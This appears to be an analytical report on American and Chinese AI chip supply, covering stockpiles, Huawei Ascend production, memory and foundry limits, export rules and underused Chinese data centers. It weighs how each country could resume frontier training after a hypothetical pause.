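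*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. The number comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since 600,000 H200s would cost around $16 billion. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

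The forecast's figure for Huawei is harder to test. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies about 60% of the 30 million H100-equivalents the world is adding this year, Huawei could make at most about 700,000. Grunewald's forecast implies 200,000. Allowing for that range, the few H200s that arrived and continued smuggling, China probably gained between 0.4 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would leave 2.2 to 3.1 million in the country at the end of the year, about 4% to 6% of the world total. If the United States kept its 72% share, it would have around 36 million, twelve to sixteen times as much.

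### Chips in storage and chips half made

A country can also have chips that are not yet in use. How much they add to a restart depends on what engineers still have to do to get them running.

Finished accelerators in storage need servers, a building with power and some weeks of testing before they can be used. Few companies will match xAI's 19 days in Memphis, and King allows three to six months for testing and commissioning when she estimates how much of a new data center is in use. The chips in Hong Kong are the clearest example of a stockpile. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have probably already received American licenses, and Beijing could release them on its own. If the reported number is right, they would add a fifth to a quarter to what is already on the mainland. Most could be used for training within a few months if Chinese companies had prepared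 data center space for them during the pause.

The United States has no comparable reserve because buyers take almost all the chips that factories make. Chip output had become the limit on new AI capacity by May 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), although some delivered chips are idle for lack of electricity.

Unfinished chips take longer because a factory must first package each die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory. Grunewald thinks China produces dies in large quantities but lacks the memory to finish them. Chinese companies hoarded memory before the United States banned its export in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that they had 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. If ChinaTalk's production counts are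 right, Huawei had used more than half of that stockpile by the end of 2025. Packaging, testing and installing what remains would probably take four to nine months, or longer if packaging capacity were short.

Unpackaged dies and memory matter most under a full freeze, because an agreement that counted only finished accelerators would let a country store these parts and package them when the freeze ended. Inspectors would have to count the memory stacks too, since each Ascend needs a known number of them.

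Companies could switch chips that already serve users to training faster than they could bring any others into use, within days if they were willing to turn customers away. The United States has many more of these chips than China, so it would gain training capacity first. China's stored and unfinished chips would become available over the following months.

### Training on Ascend chips

In 2025, Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens of text using 8,192 of the company's own Ascend chips. A standard approximation for the operations in a pretraining run is 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives about 10^25. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so Huawei had used Ascends for a run close to the 2023 frontier. A second model, Pangu Ultra MoE, had 718 billion parameters and was trained on about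 6,000 Ascends at 30% of their peak speed.

These reports come from the company that sells the chips, but they show that Ascend clusters can finish large training runs. A run that takes 29 days at 40% of peak would take 39 days at 30%, which is a tolerable slowdown.

A company without years of experience on a chip has more trouble completing a stable training run on it. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train R2 on Ascend chips, but they still could not complete a successful run. The Financial Times reported unstable performance, slow connections between chips and software inferior to Nvidia's. Most AI code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which have been in use for nearly two decades. A team moving to Ascend has to rewrite the parts that run badly and debug less familiar software. Developers could do much of that work on models below the threshold during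 a pause, so a long pause would give Chinese companies time to learn Ascend if the agreement allowed mid-sized training jobs.

Practice cannot fix the slower memory on Huawei's chips. An Ascend 910C moves data from its memory at about 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for Nvidia's H200 and about 8 for its B300, so the Huawei processor sits idle more often while data loads. Huawei makes up for this by linking 384 chips into one system, which competes with Nvidia's 72-chip racks but draws roughly four times as much electricity.

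Few of Huawei's Ascend chips are in any one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. If Colossus 2 holds a little over a million H100-equivalents, Horinger has under 100,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A three-month run of the size that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's next model would take most of the Ascend chips Huawei had made by the end of 2025, connected in one network.

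Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for their best models. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to import, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If so, the strongest Chinese models depend on smuggled chips or foreign data centers, and developers restarting on domestic chips alone would first have to switch hardware.

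### How a stock ages during a long pause

Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for accelerators in large clusters, but Meta's records for Llama 3 give a rough ceiling. Over 54 days of training, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory errors caused another 72. The cluster accumulated about 2,400 chip-years in that time, so these 220 faults amount to an annual rate of about 9%. Engineers can clear many such faults by restarting the chip, so the share of chips that fail permanently each year must be lower. After five years of use, 86% of a stock would survive at a 3% annual failure rate and 62% at 9%.

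Chips become outdated before they break, but they stay useful longer than sales of new chips suggest. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Hopper was then more than three years old, and its successor, Blackwell, had been shipping for about a year. IFP expected Hopper chips to remain highly useful through 2026.

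How ageing affects the balance depends on the kind of pause. If only training stops and factories keep working, with the chip stock growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the pause would make up only about 6% of the stock after three years. The boxed H200s in Hong Kong would hardly wear out in that time, but they would lose most of their relative value, so China would gain from them mainly by installing them early.

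Under a full freeze, neither country gets new chips, and failures shrink both stocks. China would probably lose more. Its companies cannot send smuggled chips back to Nvidia for repair, and Ascend chips have no published failure record. American companies could also set aside part of a much larger stock as spares. A treaty that allowed factories to make replacements would need to define them carefully, because otherwise a company could replace a dead H100 with a new chip several times as fast.

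### Rented chips could disappear first

Chinese companies rent compute abroad because American rules long restricted selling advanced chips to China but not using them from China. More than a third of the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's estimate is rented, but no one has a good count of rented compute. King's upper limit is 9 million H100-equivalents. She started from the 20 million sold through 2025 and subtracted chips that went to China, to companies that do not rent them out, and to American AI laboratories. Her lower limit, based on reported contracts, is 670,000, and she thinks the true number is probably close to that. Much of this compute is in Southeast Asia, and the largest known cluster is one Oracle built for ByteDance.

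Distance matters little when Chinese companies rent chips abroad for large training runs, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the data center. ChinaTalk argued that long-distance delays would prevent such runs, but one of its readers correctly disputed this on engineering grounds. Chinese models also show signs of training on Blackwell chips, which suggests that companies have already trained abroad. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, thinks the Blackwell training may have happened there. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

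On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this supply with a rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The data centers must also identify their end users. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. It took effect immediately, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

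The rule works mainly through sales of new chips. BIS (2026) had told legitimate data center operators in May that they need not stop work already under way, in the same guidance that confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences. Chinese customers may therefore keep some of the chips they rent today. But an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation will have to give up its Chinese customers, and most will probably do so. Jefferies, an investment bank, expects the rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. At an assumed $15,000 per H100-equivalent, that is 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, more than China has at home, though Nvidia could sell many of them to other buyers.

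Rented compute is risky to rely on for a restart because other people control it. Beijing can protect the chips on its own territory, including the smuggled ones, but it cannot stop Washington from changing a rule, Malaysia from enforcing one or an American cloud company from closing an account. The November rule came without the usual notice and comment, so if a pause collapsed in mutual accusations, Chinese developers could lose their foreign clusters within days. A company in the middle of a run would still have its checkpoint if it had kept a copy at home, but it would have to continue on whatever chips it had there. If those were Ascends, it would face the problems that DeepSeek could not overcome. China would face less danger if the pause ended by agreement, and its negotiators have a reason to ask for guaranteed access to rented compute before they sign.

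## How fast each side can make more chips

If factories keep running during a pause, most of the chips available when it ends will be chips that have not been made yet. American companies are adding chips far faster than Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei will make about 880,000, less than 4% as many. Neither company could raise its output quickly once training became legal again, because a chip takes months to make and a factory takes years to build.

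### From wafer to server

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer and then cuts it into dies. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is called the yield.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random at a density of D per square millimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−D×A). In Epoch's example, a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12%.

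Meanwhile, a memory maker produces thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and joins eight or more of them with vertical wires to make each HBM stack. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all advanced American chips, calls its version of this process CoWoS. Packaging mistakes are expensive because they can ruin good logic dies and good memory together.

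Finally, server makers mount the finished accelerators on boards and wire them into racks. This step can also go wrong, as when Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip Blackwell racks. In its forecasts, Epoch allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, not counting the time to build servers.

### SMIC's wafers and yields

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that makes chips at the 7-nanometre level, roughly the technology TSMC brought to market in 2018. SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company is raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

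Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and export controls keep SMIC from buying them. SMIC uses the previous generation of machines and prints the hardest layers in several passes, which slows production and makes defects more likely. Epoch does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more.

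SMIC's reported yields on 7-nanometre chips were below 50% in 2025, against about 90% at TSMC (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

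Estimates of how many advanced wafers SMIC can process differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in September 2025, put its capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Five months later, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose sources put China's current output below 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis counted capacity and Nikkei's sources counted output, which may explain part of the gap.

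Even the lower number, 20,000 wafers a month, is enough for Huawei's present production. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², and about 49 of them work at a 35% yield. An Ascend 950 has two dies and about half the speed of an H100, so one wafer gives roughly 12 H100-equivalents. A year of wafers at that rate would support almost 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Huawei will make in 2026.

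Huawei has to share those wafers. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chipmakers want SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. They consider access to it a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, which wanted to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, is presumably one of the fifteen. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Huawei's phones use chips from the same lines. Wafers may well be the main problem for a small designer with no guaranteed supply, but memory is a tighter limit for Huawei, the largest customer for AI chips.

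### Huawei's output and its plans to 2029

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same 2026 total. Few of these accelerators rely on HBM made in China.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
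| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from Chinese makers | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch considers its smuggling figures speculative. It inferred them partly from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. The total of 880,000 is also somewhat higher than would be expected from Nvidia's market share. If it is right, China may have gained up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 from all sources.

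The 950PR, which makes up half of the year's units, is of limited use for training. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, because that work needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei's training chip is the 950DT, which has the same logic dies and faster memory.

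On 17 September 2026 David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the company's next generation of Ascend chips. The training version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter, one quarter early (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Wang promised that each would double the arithmetic speed of the one before.

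Wang also described a linked system of 4,096 Ascend 960s that performs up to 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second. That is about 2 × 10^15 per chip, almost exactly the speed of Nvidia's H100, so Huawei would match Nvidia's 2022 chip in 2027. The 970 should come close to the Nvidia B200 of late 2024, so Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The gap in raw speed, now about sevenfold, will grow to roughly 17.5-fold next year as Nvidia moves to newer chips.

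Some of the speed-up in Huawei's roadmap depends on putting more silicon into each package, because SMIC's process will hardly improve. Between the 950 and the 970, speed is due to rise fourfold but transistor density by only 20%. Larger packages use more wafer area and are more likely to contain a defect, so total compute will not rise in proportion to chip speed.

A roadmap also doesn't show how many chips Huawei will make. Wang did not break down shipments, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but he said Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 linked systems based on the 910C. If each contains 384 chips, the usual number, the total is about 400,000. That is consistent with Epoch's estimate that Huawei had made some 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei also acknowledged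 it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

### The dispute over Chinese memory

Epoch argues that HBM is the main limit, partly because it expects Huawei to use up its share of the hoarded foreign memory in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and two domestic suppliers, CXMT (China's largest DRAM maker) and the much smaller XMC.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch starts from these figures, assumes that Huawei's share of the HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other chip designers grow, and adds the five-month lag. It concludes that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would total a little under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch's ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia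 produces more than 20 times as much.

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much compute. Huawei could therefore remain far behind even if China's memory makers succeed.

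Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Memory speed matters for the inference parts of reinforcement learning, where it often limits how fast chips run.

Epoch's estimate for 2026 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. The 240,000 chips in Epoch's estimate need four stacks each, or nearly a million stacks, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's account unless the unnamed manufacturer is Chinese. Part of the explanation may be that some of what Huawei calls HBM is a different kind of memory. Epoch suspects that the memory in the 950PR is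 closer to the LPDDR used in phones, and a photograph of the chip appears to show the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The faster memory in Huawei's 950DT would have to come from CXMT, XMC or smugglers.

Other analysts expect the shortage to end much sooner. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported a SemiAnalysis prediction that China could make HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by 2026. The site inferred that the bottleneck would be short-lived, but China has not made HBM3E in volume.

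A better argument for a fast ramp is that CXMT can make much more HBM by converting DRAM lines it already runs, without waiting for new buildings. HBM begins as ordinary DRAM wafers, and CXMT will devote only about 9% of its wafers to HBM in 2026. Chinese firms also had time to stockpile foreign equipment because Japan and the Netherlands were slow to adopt American controls, as The Decoder reported from SemiAnalysis' research. China is strong in packaging, and the controls don't cover most of the machines that bond one die to another. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of that year. Beijing wants 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and, according to some of Nikkei's sources, another 500,000 by 2030.

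Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, though it describes the calculation as rough. The estimate assumes that all Chinese memory makers together reach 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM, an 18-fold increase in four years. Published estimates of total Chinese DRAM capacity for 2030 are closer to 1.4 million wafers a month.

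The disagreement is mainly about the stacking step. Converting a DRAM line doesn't help if too many stacks fail, and American controls cover the machines that fill the channels for the vertical wiring and some of the machines that etch them. CXMT is also more likely to be making eight-die stacks than the twelve-die stacks that newer chips use. A delay of one or two years in getting stacking right would matter a great deal after a short pause but much less after a five-year one. Epoch's baseline is the better guide for 2027 and 2028 because China was making so little HBM in November 2026. The fast ramp is a serious possibility for 2030.

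Beijing has pressed Washington to relax the controls on HBM, and under a pause that loosened the chip trade it might ask for memory as well as Nvidia's accelerators. Epoch calculated that smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM would raise Huawei's 2028 output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considered smuggling that much memory, worth over $40 billion, implausible, but if the sales were legal the obstacle would be political. Production on that scale would also take most of SMIC's advanced capacity. At 12 H100-equivalents a wafer, 11 million require about 76,000 wafers a month, close to the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2027.

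### American designers, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory

Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 come from about 5.9 million chips, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Google's supply is growing especially fast. Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

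American companies design these chips, but most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at the most advanced processes, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and it is still expanding. Its capacity target for its newest process alone, reported in TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), is higher than SemiAnalysis' forecast for all of SMIC's advanced lines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most HBM, and Micron is the American supplier.

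American designers are short of memory and packaging, but not logic. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phone and laptop chips. But they already use nearly all the HBM and packaging, so their output can grow only as fast as suppliers add capacity.

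Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory has since become the larger constraint. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Nvidia buys about half the world's HBM, yet it is still reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because of cost and scarcity.

Unlike the United States, China has little spare capacity for making logic chips, because SMIC's lines are small and busy. Its memory shortage is also far more severe. American designers compete for a large supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while Chinese designers have barely any domestic supply.

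Because the United States relies on chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, a pause between Washington and Beijing that also froze chipmaking would have to bind TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and therefore two governments outside the negotiations. Otherwise, American companies could keep receiving chips made abroad while Chinese factories stood idle. A war or blockade around Taiwan would halt most American supply, and a pause would not protect against that. Overall, China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions of the semiconductor supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

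### Why a factory cannot hurry

The number of chips a country receives in the first five months after a pause depends on the wafers already in production when the pause ended. Even if a government ordered factories on the first day to work faster, they could not finish chips from new wafers until about the sixth month.

After that, chipmakers could increase output a little by switching lines from other products. TSMC could give AI designers wafers that would have gone into phones, but this would help only if memory and packaging were also available. CXMT could switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but it would need more stacking equipment and time for operators to learn to use it.

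Bigger increases need new tools and plants. Customers usually order advanced lithography machines a year or more ahead. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took more than two and a half years, even though the project went unusually well. Both plants benefited from TSMC's experience running the same processes in Taiwan.

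Yield takes longest to improve, because engineers have to make large numbers of wafers and trace what went wrong. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, and its yields were reportedly still below 50% three years later. Huawei will use LogicFolding, its method of stacking two logic dies to get round SMIC's limits, in phone chips for several years before putting it into an Ascend AI chip in 2030. Phone chips are a good place to learn the technique because their dies are small and run cool, and Huawei sells tens of millions of them. At the defect density in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies.

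Chip output in 2029 will therefore depend largely on what companies invest in 2026 and 2027. A country that wanted to be ready for a restart would have to order chipmaking tools at the start of the pause, without knowing when it would end. If the pause covered only training, commercial demand for inference would still give companies a reason to order them. But a pause that looked likely to last might make investors more cautious and slow expansion in both countries.

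A full freeze would make the wait much longer. Logic lines could keep making phone and laptop chips, so their operators would keep their skills, but HBM and CoWoS lines serve AI almost exclusively and would have to stop. After the freeze, the first new accelerators would take at least five months to arrive, and any significant number would probably take a year or more, because suppliers would have to rehire staff, recalibrate idle machines and recover their old yields. Chinese HBM makers would lose years of learning, while their Korean competitors would restart with processes they had already mastered.

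### What one, two and five years would add

According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin generation, whose sales the company had not booked by July.

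This is the growth in new chips each year, and the total for a pause is their sum. If a country adds A in the year before the pause and its annual additions then grow by a factor g, it adds

A × (g + g² + … + g^N)

over N years. Suppose that a pause starts in January 2027, that it covers only training, and that factories run as usual. The world added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the American share of 72% makes A about 22 million.

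Growth of 2.5-fold a year for five years is hard to believe, since it would mean nearly 100 times as many new chips in 2031 as in 2026. Epoch's forecast for Nvidia implies growth of about 2.1-fold a year until 2028. The slower American case below assumes that rate for two years and 1.5-fold a year after that.

In the low Chinese case, chipmakers use only Chinese HBM. Huawei makes about 0.35 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and just under 1 million in 2028, as in Epoch's baseline. Other designers use the rest of the memory, bringing the national totals to 0.5 and 1.4 million. National output then doubles every year. In the high case, output grows from China's total 2026 output of about 1.2 million, and Huawei reaches the top of Epoch's optimistic range in 2030. If Huawei had two-thirds of the memory, the national total that year would be 27 million. This requires growth of about 2.2-fold a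 year, which the high case extends to 2031.

| H100-equivalents added during the pause | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, growth slows | 46 million | 143 million | 830 million |
| United States, 2.5-fold growth continues | 55 million | 193 million | 3.5 billion |
| China, low case | 0.5 million | 1.9 million | 21 million |
| China, high case | 2.6 million | 8.3 million | 107 million |

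After one or two years, the United States would have added at least 17 times as much as China, a larger ratio than its current advantage in installed chips. After five years, the slower American case is about 8 times the high Chinese case and 39 times the low one. The table leaves out smuggled and imported chips, which would help China most in the first two years. The low Chinese case also leaves out chips like the 950PR, although Huawei would probably keep making some of them.

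The five-year column depends heavily on the assumptions. If American growth after 2028 were 1.3-fold a year, the American total would fall from 830 million to about 650 million. Even the low Chinese total roughly equals the world's stock at the end of 2025. China would therefore come out of a long pause with far more compute than it needs for one run of today's size, though the United States could have many times more.

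Besides more memory, the high case requires many more logic wafers. SMIC's next process might raise output from 12 to about 15 H100-equivalents per wafer. Making 27 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would then take about 150,000 wafers a month, almost twice SemiAnalysis' forecast for SMIC in 2027. China could reach 27 million by meeting part of Beijing's 2030 target or by doubling its yields. Memory makers would have to expand 18-fold at the same time, and higher yields would help only if packaging plants kept up. LogicFolding could add to the total in 2030 and 2031, though Nvidia plans to stack logic on a much denser process two years earlier.

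## Idle data centers and the time it takes to build new ones

Chips can't contribute to a restart until they are in a building that can power, cool and network them. China runs more than 500 AI data centers and, by official figures, uses little more than a third of their capacity. But most of the idle ones are small or hold weak chips, and probably none could train a frontier model in its current state. The good Chinese sites are already in use, and the largest Chinese site that analysts have measured has about a twelfth of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

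### The building wave and how much of it China uses

In 2023 China had 60 "intelligent computing centers", the official term for data centers built around AI chips, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Beijing then encouraged local officials to build more. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that public and private investors announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Newspapers were reporting a glut by October 2024 (for example, The Star's *Tech war*, 2024), but construction continued. By June 2026 more than 500 centers were in use and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures in Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Sources count the centers differently, but most of those now running probably opened after the first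 reports of a glut.

Three Chinese institutions have published rates of use, and all three are low:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing on offer in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%. A card-hour is one accelerator available for one hour.
- The research institute of Inspur, a server maker, put average use at about 30%.
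- Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, put it below 30%.

Zhang's figure is the product of two numbers given in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). Chips in these centers run at about 0.6 of the speed they should reach and are busy about half the time, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Only the idle time is spare capacity that a new customer could use. The rest of the loss comes from poor software and slow connections, which would also slow down a developer who moved in at a restart.

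Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) describes at least five ways people in the industry use "utilisation": the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the capacity earns money. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, was responding to a JPMorgan report, which cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle. That estimate also covers ordinary web hosting and cloud computing, so it is a poor guide to spare AI capacity.

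The academy's count also seems to cover only part of the country. About 430,000 accelerators running all year would supply its 3.8 billion card-hours, yet Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million chips in 2025 alone. The 2.4 billion unused card-hours equal about 270,000 chips idle all year. At 0.4 of an H100 each, the average for Chinese chips, that is about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or some 6% of the capacity inside China at the end of 2025. Applying the 36.8% utilization rate to every chip in the country would give more than a million idle H100-equivalents. The smaller number is more believable because the big companies' chips are in use. Alibaba's chief executive has told investors that almost no card in its cloud servers is idle.

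### Why the centers stood idle, and what became of them

Huxiu reports that local governments set targets for investment, racks and petaflops, while AI companies care about the price of a chip-hour and the cost of answering a request. A center could therefore meet every official target without having a customer. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a center for 1.5 billion yuan. Subsidies also attracted investors who did not know the business. Guo (2026) writes in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary in the financial newspaper Yicai, that many owners behaved like property developers, putting up a building and waiting for tenants.

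Owners had planned many of the centers for training, but demand then shifted toward inference, where users want quick answers. Western China has about 33% of the country's AI compute but only 11% of the demand. Signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, twenty times the delay that the most demanding services allow. This delay does not hinder training, so location would matter much less when developers restarted it.

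The chips are a harder problem. According to Guo, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running near full load and have sold their new capacity in advance. Centers with lesser Chinese brands are mostly idle, because those chips come with little software and customers would have to adapt their models at their own risk.

Since then the market has split. The best platforms sell 90% to 95% of their capacity, while small operators lose money and have abandoned some projects half built. Sinnet, a listed data center company, lost about 759 million yuan in 2025, the year it installed a record 26,000 racks, and only about 60% of its racks had equipment in them. The state planning agency has tightened the rules for new large centers. It also wants to connect existing ones into a national network, which by mid-2026 covered about 70% of the country's AI compute. The network makes spare capacity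 easier to find, but linking chips from different makers for one job still wastes much of their speed. A new center in Zhengzhou has handed out free computing vouchers to local firms, according to Sixth Tone.

### What frontier training asks of a building

The racks in an AI center draw far more power than ordinary ones. A "standard rack" in Chinese statistics draws 2.5 kilowatts. Huawei's design for AI centers allows 20 to 50 kilowatts a rack, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei AI Data Center Reference Design*, and Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks draw about 120. An old hall may have enough electricity in total but no way to deliver enough of it to each AI rack. The floor also has to bear the racks' weight, and the ceiling has to be high enough to fit pipes and cables.

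All of that electricity turns into heat. Fans can cool a rack of moderate density, but above a few tens of kilowatts operators generally run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. Refitting a hall for liquid cooling requires new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and usually more cooling equipment outside. The three zones of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have very few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, concluded from satellite images that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

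Few centers are big enough for pretraining. A center with 1,000 average Chinese chips has about 400 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, it would take about 20 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take two years, and finishing in a month would require about 250,000 of them on one fast network.

Several sites can share a training run if the links between them are fast enough. Each site trains on its own share of the data, and the sites combine their changes to the weights at intervals. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way in 2023, over a private network between its own buildings. China has an experimental optical network linking 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports its builders' claim that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single site, but testing that claim would take a large training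 run. Joining dozens of small centers with different chips is much harder than joining a few large ones with the same chip, because the fastest machines have to wait for the slowest.

Small centers could still do the inference part of reinforcement learning if the model fits in their chips' memory and someone makes the software run on them.

### How many idle halls could be used

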